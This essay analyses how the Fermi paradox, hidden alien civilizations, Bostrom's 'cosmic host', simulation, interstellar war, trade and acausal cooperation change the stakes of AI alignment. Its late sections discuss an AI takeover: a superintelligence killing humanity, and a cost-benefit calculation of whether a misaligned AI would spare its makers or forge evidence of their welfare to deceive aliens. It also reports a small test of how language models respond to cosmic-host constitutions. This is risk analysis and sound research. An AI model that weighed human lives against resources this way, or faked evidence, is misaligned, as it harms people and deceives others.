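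Tomasik argues that, for people who also value future lives, a late filter makes helping people now more attractive relative to far-future work. Grace's model worlds can illustrate this if everyone at our stage makes the same choice. Suppose relief work helps a billion people on each planet, while alignment work adds one percentage point to the chance that an expansion supporting 10²³ people goes well.

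| Where the filter lies | Civilizations choosing | Relief helps | Alignment helps, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind us | 1 | 10⁹ people | 10²¹ people |
| Mostly ahead | 1 billion | 10¹⁸ people | 10²¹ people |

Both worlds produce one expanding civilization on average, so alignment achieves the same in each. If the filter is ahead, though, alignment's advantage over relief falls from a factor of a trillion to a thousand. Alignment is still the better choice in that case, as Tomasik thinks far-future work might be, but anyone who suspects that the figure of 10²³ is more than a thousand times too high should prefer relief.

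### How much of the advice survives?

Hanson's call for caution is more convincing as a way to delay disaster than as a way to get through a severe filter. Taking care with physics experiments is a good way to delay disaster, because it requires little sacrifice and protects everyone. A refuge does much less for most people now alive, since its value lies mainly in the generations that might follow the survivors. It may still be worth building because of the ordinary chance that a disaster kills nearly everyone but leaves a few people able to rebuild. Sacrificing economic growth is harder to justify, because much of the loss would fall on people alive now.

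Bostrom's advice to give up hope of settling the galaxy is reasonable as a forecast if we know that the filter is ahead. We don't know that, and someone who still sees a 1% chance of settling the galaxy has good reason to work for it.

A possible Great Filter ahead is a weak reason to move effort from AI to dangers that would leave a planet silent. If we focus on the worlds where our efforts could achieve the most, the filter is probably behind us, and the silence is not evidence about which future danger is worst. Pandemic prevention may still deserve more money than it gets, but that depends on how likely pandemics are, how much the money would reduce the risk, and how much survival is worth compared with alignment.

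Naudé's advice to speed up AI depends on how soon aliens might threaten us. Cook found a negligible chance of seeing or meeting expanding civilizations within a thousand years, even under SIA, but hidden aliens could be closer. Cook quotes Matthew Barnett's estimate, which Barnett calls "non-robust", that the search for alien signals has a 0.1% to 0.2% chance of directly causing human extinction over the next thousand years. If the higher figure is right, the risk is spread evenly, and our own advanced AI would remove it completely, then building that AI ten years earlier would reduce this risk by 0.002 percentage points. Rushing would do more harm than good if it raised the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than that.

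Naudé himself says that nobody had solved the alignment problem when he wrote. He also suggests that superintelligence might be the technology that every civilization discovers and none survives, which would be a strong reason not to hurry. Being ten years further along would also make little difference against aliens with a head start of millions of years. His argument still gives some reason to build advanced AI eventually.

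The case for economic growth has the same problem with timescales. Naudé compares a civilization too poor to settle space with Easter Island, which collapsed after its people could no longer build ocean-going canoes. The comparison gives a reason to avoid permanent stagnation, but a few decades of slower growth would make almost no difference on a galactic timescale.

His call for more research on the Fermi paradox holds up better. Hanson wanted this research done before humanity made any major sacrifice, and Tomasik thinks the expected value of further study is large. But a discovery might change our forecasts more than our priorities. Finding independent life on Mars could make many people think that a filter lies ahead. People who counted only the effects of their own actions, and still gave the coin toss a 1% chance, would have no reason to change how they worked for the long-term future.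 The discovery would matter more to people already unsure whether to work for that future or for those alive today.

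## What if advanced civilizations exist but stay quiet?

Advanced civilizations could be common without astronomers seeing any of them. If they never leave their own planetary systems, almost all of the reachable universe is still open to Earth. If they already control the galaxies around us and hide it, Earth's share S could be close to zero. They might also watch younger civilizations and decide how far any AI from Earth, aligned or misaligned, may spread.

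### Civilizations that stay at home

Foresight Institute's *A Simple Model of Grabby Aliens*, a summary of a talk by Hanson, describes quiet aliens as isolated civilizations that hardly spread beyond home and eventually end. If every galaxy of 100 billion stars had a thousand of them, each keeping one star, they would hold one star in 100 million, so S would hardly change. They would not take the other stars if humanity failed, so they would not raise the replacement fraction q. We would then gain as much from alignment and survival as if we were alone.

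Staying at home might even be sensible. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a given amount of energy could support up to 10³⁰ times as much computing in the very distant future, when the universe is colder. On their figures, converting the Earth's mass to energy then would power more computation than burning the whole observable universe would today. A civilization with limited ambitions could stay on its own planet and wait. Sandberg and his colleagues don't think this explains the silence, because a single impatient civilization would still be visible, and staying at home is risky if a more expansive neighbour turns up.

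### Owners who are asleep

The main proposal is the aestivation hypothesis, named after the habit some animals have of sleeping through the hot season. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, proportional to the temperature of whatever absorbs the waste heat. Advanced computers could avoid most erasures, but not the ones that correct errors. The radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. As space expands, this radiation will cool for about 1.4 trillion years, to a minimum of roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees. A civilization that wanted to compute as much as possible would therefore expand early to secure its matter, then shut nearly everything down and wait for space to cool.

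Sleeping owners would leave the stars alone, since a star radiates away only a tiny part of its mass. They would also have to keep control of their territory. Sandberg and his co-authors say that they must either limit how far young civilizations inside it develop or eventually bring them into their own system. If we live in such a territory, S is whatever the owners allow.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that civilizations have no reason to sleep yet. Waiting saves energy only if waste heat has to go into the background radiation, and today it can go elsewhere. An engine running between a hot object and a cold one can supply the energy for erasing bits and release the waste heat into the cold object. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the two objects are from reaching the same temperature,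 regardless of the background temperature. Waiting would help only once a civilization had taken all the matter within its reach and brought it to a uniform temperature. Until then, it has good reason to keep acquiring matter.

This removes the motive for sleeping, at least in Bennett and colleagues' simple model. The region could still have owners who hide for other reasons.

### Silent rulers

One such reason is curiosity. Vinding (2023), in *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?*, argues that an old civilization would want to study young ones to learn what kinds of rivals it might one day meet. Young civilizations may be rare, and interfering with them would spoil the observation.

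In 2024, Magnus Vinding, who writes on ethics and the long-term future, developed this idea into a scenario of "silent cosmic rulers". Like the visible civilizations in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness*, they expand over enormous distances, but they change nothing we would notice. They let new life arise in their territory but prevent any newcomer from matching their technology. They may do this out of curiosity, to hide from rivals, or to stay thinly spread so that their own colonies don't diverge.

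A single rebellious faction could break the silence, but Vinding argues that a much stronger majority could keep rebels in check. Civilizations would not all have to agree, either, because the first to arise within a billion light years could impose silence on those that came later.

Vinding also argues from our own existence. Visible expanders prevent people like us from arising in their territory, but silent rulers don't, so a universe with silent rulers contains more people in our position. The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours universes with more such people. It therefore favours silent rulers over visible expanders and, probably by orders of magnitude, over a universe where civilizations are too rare to meet. Vinding treats this as a reason to take the idea seriously, not as proof. The same reasoning would favour other crowded universes, including one where nobody can travel between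 stars.

Vinding gives a 10% prior probability that some advanced civilization could have reached us by now, and a 10% chance that it would then keep a presence around Earth. Together, these give a 1% chance that one is already here. He thinks such visitors would have a 10% chance of leaving no trace, so if we have seen nothing truly unusual, the probability falls to about 0.1%.

He reads the evidence as showing that people do occasionally see truly unusual objects in the sky, and his figures then raise the probability of visitors from 1% to about 17%. Nearly all of that rise comes from his guess that such sightings would occur in only 1.5% of worlds without visitors. If secret aircraft and honest mistakes would produce them in 30% of those worlds, the sightings are not evidence for or against visitors, and the probability stays at 1%.

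Vinding suggests in *Essays on UFOs and Related Conjectures* that alien rulers would watch a young civilization more closely as it approached the physical limits of technology, and might then permanently halt its development. He estimates that humanity could reach the limits of computing power within about 250 years at present rates of growth. Advanced AI would presumably shorten that time.

If quiet civilizations kept everything that came from Earth inside the solar system, neither an aligned AI nor a misaligned one could spread to other galaxies. Whether AI was aligned would then affect the future of one planetary system instead of billions of galaxies.

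### How much should hidden owners count?

The main reply is again the leverage objection, which holds that even if such worlds are fairly likely, our choices achieve too little in them to matter much. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that hidden owners exist and leave us 1% of the space that would otherwise be ours. The expected stakes are then 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 1%, or 90.1% of the original, and only 0.1 percentage points of that comes from the worlds with hidden owners.

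| Credence in hidden owners | Expected stakes, compared with no owners | Part of those stakes that lies in worlds with owners |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 1% |
| 90% | 10.9% | 8% |
| 99% | 2% | 50% |

So hidden owners lower the stakes of alignment roughly in proportion to how likely we think they are. Vinding notes that this moves some of our expected impact towards helping beings in the short term. At a 10% credence, alignment loses a tenth of its value relative to relieving poverty, which would change the ranking only for someone who already thought the two were nearly equal. The worlds with owners make up half of the stakes only when the credence reaches 99%.

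SIA could raise someone's credence that high, but it would not give these worlds more decision weight, because the number of civilizations cancels out as it does in other crowded worlds. The weight depends instead on how much space the rulers leave to all the civilizations together. Suppose silent rulers let a thousand civilizations like ours arise in a region of 100 units and leave each of them a thousandth of a unit, or one unit in all. If that world and one where we have the whole region to ourselves were equally likely to begin with, the world where we are alone would get 100 times the decision weight.

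The reply is weaker if the owners' treatment of us depends on the AI we build. Suppose they would usually leave us one unit, but would give an aligned AI they trusted 50 units that they would otherwise leave empty. With a 10% credence in such owners, the expected stakes fall only to about 95% of the original. The credence at which worlds with such owners make up half of the stakes drops from 99% to about 67%.

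Vinding makes a bolder argument against the reply. If rulers are already here, they control far more than humanity may ever have, so a tiny effect on them could matter more than a large effect on ourselves. He suggests we might influence them by changing what they expect from the other civilizations they will meet. They may expect more cooperation if we cooperate, and more conflict if we prepare to fight. He adds that individuals who want to improve the future may have little influence over humanity's descendants anyway, and that the rulers might be better informed and more willing to change their minds.

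If the rulers control 100,000 units and our conduct changes the value of what they do by 0.1%, the effect is worth 100 units, as much as our entire share in a world without them. With a 10% credence that the rulers exist, the expected effect is 10 units. If humanity had only a 10% chance of ever expanding, the expected stakes in worlds without rulers would be 9 units.

An effect that large is hard to believe, because rulers who had already watched thousands of civilizations would learn very little from one more. We also don't know which effect to aim for. Vinding himself points out that it might be better for the rulers to prepare for conflict if the other civilizations they will meet are much worse than they are. If we can't tell whether our influence would help or harm, its possible size gives us no clear reason to do anything in particular.

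### Bostrom's cosmic host

In the draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that powerful beings probably exist and that we should take their wishes into account when we build superintelligence. He calls them the "cosmic host", meaning the entities, whatever they are, whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They could be galaxy-spanning civilizations, superintelligent AIs, gods, or people running a simulation we live in.

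His case rests mostly on civilizations we could never reach. If space is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilizations, and some theories in physics imply a vast number of other universes. He is much less confident about the observable universe, which he thinks is arguably unlikely to contain anyone else. A host beyond our reach takes none of our territory, so S could be as large as if we were alone.

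Such a host could still affect our decisions. Suppose we care about how people in an unreachable galaxy live, and the host there treats them better if it predicts that civilizations like ours will respect its wishes. We then have a reason to respect those wishes, even though no signal will ever pass between us. This resembles anthropic decision theory, except that the host is not a copy of us, so it must be able to predict us.

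Bostrom suggests that members of the host may have settled on shared norms, and that we would have moral as well as selfish reasons to follow them. One moral reason is that guests should respect house rules even if they seem odd. Another is that, on some views of ethics, beings who know far more than we do are more likely to be right about morality. He therefore wants any superintelligence we build to be a "good cosmic citizen" that cooperates, respects the host's norms and doesn't insist that human values prevail everywhere.

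He also thinks the host may want us to build superintelligence, because a superintelligence would be better than we are at working out the norms and acting on them. The host would want this only if it expected good results. Suppose it values a cooperative superintelligence at 1, a quarrelsome one at −3, and no superintelligence at 0. It would then want us to build one only if the chance of it being cooperative was above 75%.

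Bostrom thinks the host would hardly care about a delay in itself but would dislike one that made it likely we would never build superintelligence. A leading developer that pauses for six months to check its safety measures does little harm, since its competitors will soon catch up. A worldwide ban of the same length might worry the host more, because public opinion could harden and the agencies enforcing the ban could grow stronger. If the risk of never building superintelligence stays low, he thinks the host may prefer that we solve alignment first.

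One reason the host might want us to succeed at alignment is that human desires are fairly easy to satisfy. Most of us would take a certain galaxy over a 1% chance of a hundred galaxies, and a superintelligence with such preferences would be easy for the host to accommodate. Misaligned AIs may be greedier. But Bostrom allows that if misaligned AIs usually end up with the same goal, and the host consists mostly of such AIs, it might prefer that we fail.

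So the cosmic host doesn't clearly raise or lower the stakes of alignment. It adds another aim, cooperation with others, which an AI aligned with human wishes could still fail to meet. Bostrom thinks it might be technically easier to build a superintelligence with modest, host-friendly aims than to align one fully with human wishes. That would be useful even if no host existed, since an AI with modest aims would probably be less dangerous to us too.

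### Can we know what the host wants?

*God the Cosmic Host and AI Creation* (2024) welcomes Bostrom's paper from a religious and transhumanist point of view and argues that we can't coherently trust in a superhuman future for humanity while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. But the two positions are consistent if life or intelligence is extremely rare, because we could then be the first in our region to get this far.

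A more critical analysis appeared in March 2026. *What can we say about the cosmic host* argues that Bostrom's case is like a ladder on which each rung depends on the ones below:

- **Rationality.** Human ideas of rational behaviour apply to aliens and superintelligent AIs.
- **Coordination.** At least some advanced civilizations can coordinate on a very large scale.
- **Preferences.** They have stable preferences about what happens across the cosmos.
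- **Normativity.** Some of those preferences give us moral or practical reasons to act.
- **Discoverability.** A superintelligence could find out what the preferences are.

If each of these had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 17%.

The post questions several steps in the argument. Octopuses and dolphins cope well with their surroundings without building radio telescopes, so an alien mind could be highly capable without reasoning in ways we would recognize. Messages between distant civilizations take so long that agreements would be hard to negotiate or enforce. If one civilization is strong enough to impose its will, the result is domination rather than a shared norm, which would leave us with a practical reason to obey but a weaker moral one. Other civilizations may also have no interest in what happens elsewhere. The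 post concludes that humility towards the host is sensible but hard to practise without knowing the host's norms.

The post also describes a test of how language models respond to the idea. Several models, each given a different philosophical outlook, debated and amended a short set of principles for an AI. Another model then combined their amendments into two constitutions, one written with a 10% credence in the cosmic host and the other with 90%. Leading models were then given these constitutions and asked to choose between actions in 30 moral dilemmas drawn from science fiction, fantasy and indigenous stories. In each dilemma, one answer favoured human welfare, another the reduction of suffering and a third the host's presumed wishes.

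The models differed more by developer than by constitution. GPT-5.1 mostly chose to reduce suffering and Claude Opus 4.5 strongly favoured human welfare, whichever constitution they had. Gemini 3 Pro was the easiest to steer and picked the host's side more often under the 90% constitution.

In another test, two copies of the same model discussed Bostrom's paper for about twenty rounds. Claude 3 Opus drifted into blissful, mystical language, then remarked on this and went back to analysis. Some conversations also included the sharp criticism that the paper's talk of a cosmic host can hide political questions about what humanity wants from AI.

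These results are early, and the author warns that the models may have been repeating learned habits, since the dilemmas came from a kind of fiction that was probably in their training data. We can't learn from the tests whether a host exists. They give some reason to doubt that an AI will defer to cosmic norms just because it is instructed to. Bostrom's hope that superintelligence would be more willing than we are to follow those norms remains untested.

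### If we live in a simulation

The simulation hypothesis is the extreme case of hidden ownership. The simulators would control everything around us, down to the laws of physics, and S would be zero. A 10% credence in this hypothesis reduces the expected stakes to 90% of the original, almost the same as a 10% credence in owners who leave us 1%.

As with other owners, the simulators' plans might depend on what we do. Bostrom considers one simulation set to run until a fixed date and another set to run until someone builds superintelligence. Delaying superintelligence would prolong the second but not the first. He also notes that simulators might be able to continue the lives of people who died in the simulation, so those people might live on even after it ends. Nobody inside could tell which of these was true, so the possibility that we are simulated gives us little reason to hasten or delay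 superintelligence.

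## Could an AI from Earth harm other civilizations, or be restrained by them?

Other civilizations could lower the stakes of alignment by leaving less space for people and AI from Earth, but they could also raise the stakes. An AI built here might kill aliens, fight them, trade with them, or cooperate with civilizations it could never meet. The prospect of meeting aliens might also change how it treats humans.

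### What an expanding AI could do to others

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A page of its online supplement, *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, contains a parable in which a new superintelligence kills everyone on Earth, mines the Sun for hydrogen and spreads at nearly the speed of light. It dismantles other stars along the way, killing young alien civilizations that depend on some of them. It then fills galaxy after galaxy with elaborate puppet shows that nobody watches.

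Yudkowsky and Soares say they would welcome a universe full of strange minds. They object to handing it to the first superintelligence because they think most possible minds wouldn't value variety, and an AI with a head start could prevent every other civilization in its region from existing. They call this "a cosmic paradox of tolerance".

Young civilizations that hold only their own planets barely affect S, but there could be very many of them. If one galaxy in a thousand had a civilization of ten billion people, a misaligned AI that occupied 100 million galaxies could kill 10¹⁵ people, more than 100,000 times the present population of Earth. These deaths would count on a person-affecting view too. If life is extremely rare, there may be no such civilizations within the AI's reach.

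An AI could also damage civilizations that already hold territory. Let D be the amount of space they hold, a its value per unit, and d the fraction that a misaligned AI would destroy but an aligned one would not. The gain from alignment is then S(v − u) + d × D × a.

Suppose Earth's share is 5 units of territory, worth 1 each under an aligned AI, and other civilizations hold 80 units worth 0.5 each. If a misaligned AI would destroy 5% of their territory, a loss of 2 in value, the gain from alignment rises from 5 to 7. But the gain from preventing extinction falls. If survivors have an even chance of aligning their AI, and aliens would take 64% of Earth's share in our absence, preventing extinction gains 0.9 before counting this harm. The expected harm is 1, so survival becomes slightly worse than extinction.

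The 5% is invented, and it may be too high for neighbours as advanced as the AI. Soares thinks evolved aliens or their AI might well overpower a humanity that never built superintelligence, so these aliens may be able to defend themselves. An AI that faithfully served human wishes might also start wars, and d counts only the extra damage that misalignment would cause.

### War

Tristan Cook's study for the Center on Long-Term Risk includes a simple model of war between expanding civilizations. With probability p, each keeps its own territory; otherwise, they fight over everything. A civilization's chance of winning equals its share of the space they all hold. The winner gets all the space it could have reached if no other civilization had existed, and the losers get nothing.

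Let R be the territory Earth's successors would have if no one else existed, and F the fraction of space that all expanding civilizations end up holding. Measuring S and R as fractions of the affectable universe, the expected territory is

**p × S + (1 − p) × (S ÷ F) × R.**

In Cook's less crowded example world, Earth gets 31% of the affectable universe, about half of the 63% it could reach alone (R). If the civilizations fill nearly all the space, so that F is close to 1, certain peace is worth 31%, certain war about 20%, and an even chance of each about 25%. War loses resources on average because the winner's probes are too slow to reach everything it has won.

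If Earth's successors were alone, they would have nobody to fight and would keep the full 63%. The prospect of war therefore gives a total utilitarian some reason to put more weight on worlds without neighbours. Cook finds that if war is likely enough, a total utilitarian should act as if Earth's successors had no neighbours.

His formula probably exaggerates this effect. Under anthropic decision theory (ADT), a total utilitarian initially gives 0.2% of the decision weight to worlds where we are alone. If war halved the value of every other world, that share would rise to only about 0.4%.

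The term S ÷ F is supposed to be a probability, but it can exceed 1. F is an average over the whole universe, so if civilizations are very rare, F might be 1% while S is 63%. The printed formula then puts the chance of winning at 6,300%, which greatly inflates the weight of nearly empty worlds.

Cook's conclusion would still hold if wars were very destructive. Even if war were certain, it would have to destroy about 99.8% of the value in crowded worlds before worlds where we are alone got half of the weight.

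Cook discusses vacuum decay as a hypothetical weapon that could cause damage on that scale. If empty space is not in its most stable state, advanced technology might create a bubble of more stable space that expands at up to the speed of light and destroys everything inside it. A civilization might create one by accident, or deliberately to deny territory to an enemy. In one of Cook's examples, about half of space is eventually lost if one civilization in a thousand creates a bubble soon after reaching our stage. The danger would end after roughly 200 billion years, when cosmic expansion has moved groups of galaxies too far apart for a bubble to cross between them.

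Cook calls this highly speculative, and nobody knows whether such a weapon is possible. If it is, a misaligned AI could do damage far beyond the territory it controls, or extract concessions by threatening to use the weapon.

An AI may be more willing to fight the more it wants extra space. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) predicts that beings inclined to cooperate will cooperate more as they become richer and safer, because they benefit less and less from extra resources.

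For example, an AI might value territory on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase is worth one point. Keeping 50 units for certain would be worth about 1.7 points, while an even gamble between 100 units and 1 unit would average only 1 point, so the AI would choose peace. An AI that valued every unit equally would get 50 from peace and an average of 50.5 from the gamble, so it would fight if fighting used up almost none of its resources. Making an AI easily satisfied might therefore protect its neighbours, even if its other aims were wrong.

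### Trade

Cook's trade model has the opposite effect. An average utilitarian civilization can spend one unit of resources on something another civilization wants, and in return the other civilization improves lives by as much as x units would have. The trade is worthwhile if x is greater than 1. For example, a civilization with no interest in animals might spare billions of them from suffering in exchange for a little energy.

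The proportion of available trades that return more than x is e^(−kx), where a smaller k means better trades. (Cook's printed formula for how returns are distributed has k in the wrong place, but his percentages match this version.)

| k | Trades worth making | Trades that return at least double | Average return on worthwhile trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 14% | 2 units |
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% | 11 units |

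An average utilitarian who uses ADT and Cook's balanced prior starts with about 11% of the decision weight on worlds with other civilizations. Suppose our successors could trade everything they had at the average return in the last column. If k were 1, their influence in those worlds would double, and the weight would rise to about 20%. If k were 0.1, their influence would grow elevenfold, and the weight would reach 58%. Someone who expects very profitable trade should therefore act as if other civilizations exist, as Cook concludes, but modest gains would not be enough to justify this.

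We have no evidence about the value of k. Civilizations may also struggle to agree on anything across distances that light takes billions of years to cross. Cook notes that we could exchange messages with only part of the region we could reach.

If trade works, it raises the stakes of alignment in particular. An aligned AI could use Earth's share to buy things we value, while a misaligned AI would buy whatever it wanted. If Earth's share were 5 units and trade doubled its value on average, an aligned future would be worth 10 units instead of 5. A misaligned future would still be worth nothing to us unless the AI happened to want something good.

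### Why any of this might matter now

The first meeting with an expanding civilization is probably hundreds of millions of years away, and by then our descendants should know far more about how to handle it. But Cook again argues that an early AI may lock in its values and commitments, so people who shape it now could reduce the chance of war much later. He recommends Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda on preventing conflict and other failures of cooperation involving advanced AI.

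This answer is more convincing for a misaligned AI than for an aligned one. If an aligned AI can change its mind and listens to people, its designers can leave decisions about how to deal with aliens to later generations. A misaligned AI may never let anyone correct it, so whatever attitude it starts with toward other civilizations could be permanent.

Even a good civilization can make an irreversible mistake in a "commitment race". Suppose two AIs dispute 100 units of space. If one can credibly promise to fight unless it gets 70, the other does better to accept 30 than to fight. So each has a reason to promise first. If both demand 70 before learning of the other's promise, their demands add up to 140 and they fight. In *Implications of ECL*, Lukas Finnveden suggests it might be wise to keep early AI systems from thinking about such matters until they and we are more competent.

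Magnus Vinding calls for "cosmic AI safety", which would consider how our AI might affect other powerful civilizations. He thinks even a slight influence could matter enormously, because meetings between such civilizations could be the most important events in the universe. He suspects that people neglect this possibility partly because it is so distant, and partly because they care more about human survival than about good outcomes everywhere. He also cites Hanson's suggestion that we could matter even if we died out, because civilizations that had observed us, but not yet one another, might use what they knew of us to coordinate.

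Vinding admits that the idea is speculative and that it is unclear what anyone should do about it. He mainly recommends more research. One critic accepts that we will inevitably influence other civilizations but doubts that we will ever find strong evidence about whether our influence makes things better or worse.

Vinding replies that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the considerations balanced exactly. If the ones we know slightly favor one side, and the ones we don't know are equally likely to favor either, we should still lean toward the side that the known ones favor. The critic answers that deep uncertainty does not mean believing the odds are exactly even. A person might think the chance that an action helps lies anywhere between 30% and 70%, without settling on a single figure.

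This disagreement matters more for ambitious plans, such as trying to influence alien politics by example, than for simple precautions like not building an AI that enjoys harming others or refuses every compromise. Such an AI would probably be a bad neighbour to almost any civilization, and it would also be dangerous to us.

### Cooperation without contact

Some galaxies are so far away that no signal from Earth will ever reach them. In 2017, Caspar Oesterheld introduced the idea that we might still be able to cooperate with people there. This idea is now usually called "evidential cooperation in large worlds" (ECL).

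Suppose two such civilizations can each produce 10 units of what they value themselves, or 15 units of what the other values. If they reason so similarly that they are certain to make the same choice, each gets 15 by helping the other and only 10 by helping itself. Neither choice causes the other, but a civilization's choice to help is good evidence that the other is helping too. If their choices match only with probability c and are otherwise independent, helping is worthwhile only if 15c is greater than 10, or c is more than two-thirds.

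In a universe with a vast number of civilizations, weak connections to many of them could add up. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), therefore recommends benefiting other cooperators' values whenever we can do so more efficiently than benefiting our own. One suggestion is to build AI that cooperates with other value systems. In a discussion of the LessWrong version, its writers agreed that the argument depends on caring about events outside the region we can affect.

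Causal decision theorists reject the idea because our choices have no causal effect in those places. It also fails if our choices are evidence only about civilizations that already share our values, because helping civilizations with different values would then gain us nothing that pursuing our own values would not.

Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, estimates how much more we should care about making even a misaligned AI treat other civilizations well. Three quantities determine the answer in his model:

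- f, the average overlap between our values and those of distant civilizations, from 0 to 1;
- A, how strongly our choices are connected with those of civilizations that share our values;
- B, the same for civilizations that do not share them.

ECL then multiplies the value of helping a random distant civilization by 1 + (B ÷ A) × (1 − f) ÷ f.

To estimate f, Finnveden supposes a one-third chance that he will settle on simple values, such as maximizing pleasure, which a third of evolved civilizations would share. Otherwise he expects to have complicated values and to care about benefits to aliens 10% as much as benefits to his own civilization. This gives an average f of about 18%. He guesses that B is a third of A, which makes the multiplier about 2.5 and raises the value of helping aliens from 18% to about 45% of the value of helping ourselves. He calls these numbers wild guesses and gives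 a range of 1.5 to 10 for the multiplier.

The multiplier depends heavily on how much someone already cares about aliens. If B is still a third of A, a person who valued aliens' benefits at 1% would multiply that percentage by 34, while a person who valued them at 90% would multiply it by only about 1.04.

These figures apply to values that evolved on other planets. Finnveden is less sure that we should also help distant misaligned AIs, because their minds and circumstances probably differ more from ours and our choices are weaker evidence of theirs. In any case, he doesn't think ECL makes preventing misalignment much less important. It would add some value to backup plans, such as avoiding spite in case alignment fails.

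### Would an AI spare its makers?

A misaligned AI might keep humanity alive to make a good impression on other civilizations. It can't be sure that none exist, and killing everyone is irreversible. If civilizations it meets later learn how it treated its makers, they may refuse to trade with it or even punish it. The AI could reason that sparing humanity takes few resources compared with what it might lose.

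*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people then living, on average, with a 25% chance of human extinction. One reason it gives for an AI to keep humans alive is that others might compensate the AI for doing so. Aliens might do this after meeting the AI, or distant civilizations might do it through cooperation without contact. Finnveden suggests that an AI that accepted ECL might give humanity a utopia the size of the solar system. But someone elsewhere would have to value saving a civilization like ours more than the other things they could use the same resources for.

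One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI's expansion by about a month. At Ord's rate of loss, the AI would lose one part in 60 billion of the reachable universe in that time. If a good reputation would eventually increase the AI's resources by 1%, the delay would be worth accepting even if the chance that anyone cared were one in 600 million.

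However, the risk of leaving humans alive may matter more to the AI than the delay. Living humans might build a rival to it or side with its enemies, and the same comment says killing most people might be the easiest way to win a conflict. If sparing us carried a one-in-a-million risk of losing everything, the expected loss would be about 60,000 times that from the delay. Sparing us would then be worthwhile only if the AI had at least a one-in-10,000 chance of earning the 1% reward.

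The lack of visible aliens would not necessarily make that chance too small. Even under the self-sampling assumption and Cook's bearish prior, there is an 8% chance that other civilizations exist in a volume the size of the observable universe. The AI would still need reason to think they would care how it treated us and could find out.

Other civilizations may not care whether an AI from Earth killed its makers. If most expanding powers are misaligned AIs that killed their own makers, they have little reason to punish another AI for doing the same. Some might even see an AI's mercy toward its makers as a sign of weakness. Bostrom's cosmic host could have norms about how creators should be treated, but nobody knows what those norms would be.

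Aliens might also find it difficult to learn how an AI had treated humans. The AI could kill everyone and forge evidence of a happy human population, or keep detailed records and recreate some humans if anyone asked. Aliens who expected such tricks would ignore whatever they were shown, so the AI would have no reason to provide honest evidence. An AI could probably also learn much about evolved aliens from records and simulations of humans, which weakens the suggestion that it might keep humans alive for that purpose.

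Yudkowsky and Soares argue that advanced AIs might not need to judge each other by past behaviour. They could inspect each other's minds, or jointly build a third AI that both trusted. If so, an AI would not need to spare humanity as a signal to other AIs. One reply is that an AI would make itself vulnerable by opening its mind to a stronger or more deceptive stranger, so it might prefer evidence from the outside world. That is plausible for a first meeting between unequal powers, but such evidence could still be forged.

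Whether the AI spares us also depends on its decision theory. If it cares only about what its actions cause, it will spare us only if it expects aliens to learn what it did or has some other use for us. An AI that treats its choices as evidence about its prospects might or might not spare us, because it could see ruthlessness as a sign that it is the kind of AI that succeeds. An AI that chooses as if setting the policy for all similar minds has more reason to spare us, provided it would benefit if all such AIs respected their makers.

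*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes strengthening the incentive by messaging other civilizations now, including any around Sun-like stars in the Andromeda galaxy. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light years away, so an AI would have to wait about five million years for a reply before concluding that nobody there had heard. The message would also arrive before an AI's probe launched at the same time, by about 600,000 years if the probe travelled at 80% of the speed of light, but by only about 25,000 years at 99%.

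Expanding civilizations in Andromeda would probably have reached us already unless they started within the last few million years, so anyone who heard the warning would more likely be young or quiet. Young civilizations might gain time to prepare but would have little power to punish an AI, and quiet ones may already know about us. The warning could also attract hostile attention. The proposal seems to have a small benefit and a risk that is hard to estimate.

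Even if an AI spared us, it might keep us in poor conditions or give us no say in our future. If it let us live well but confined us to one planetary system, that could prevent most of the loss from misalignment in the view of someone who cares mainly about people already alive. Someone who adds up value across galaxies would still count almost all of the value as lost.
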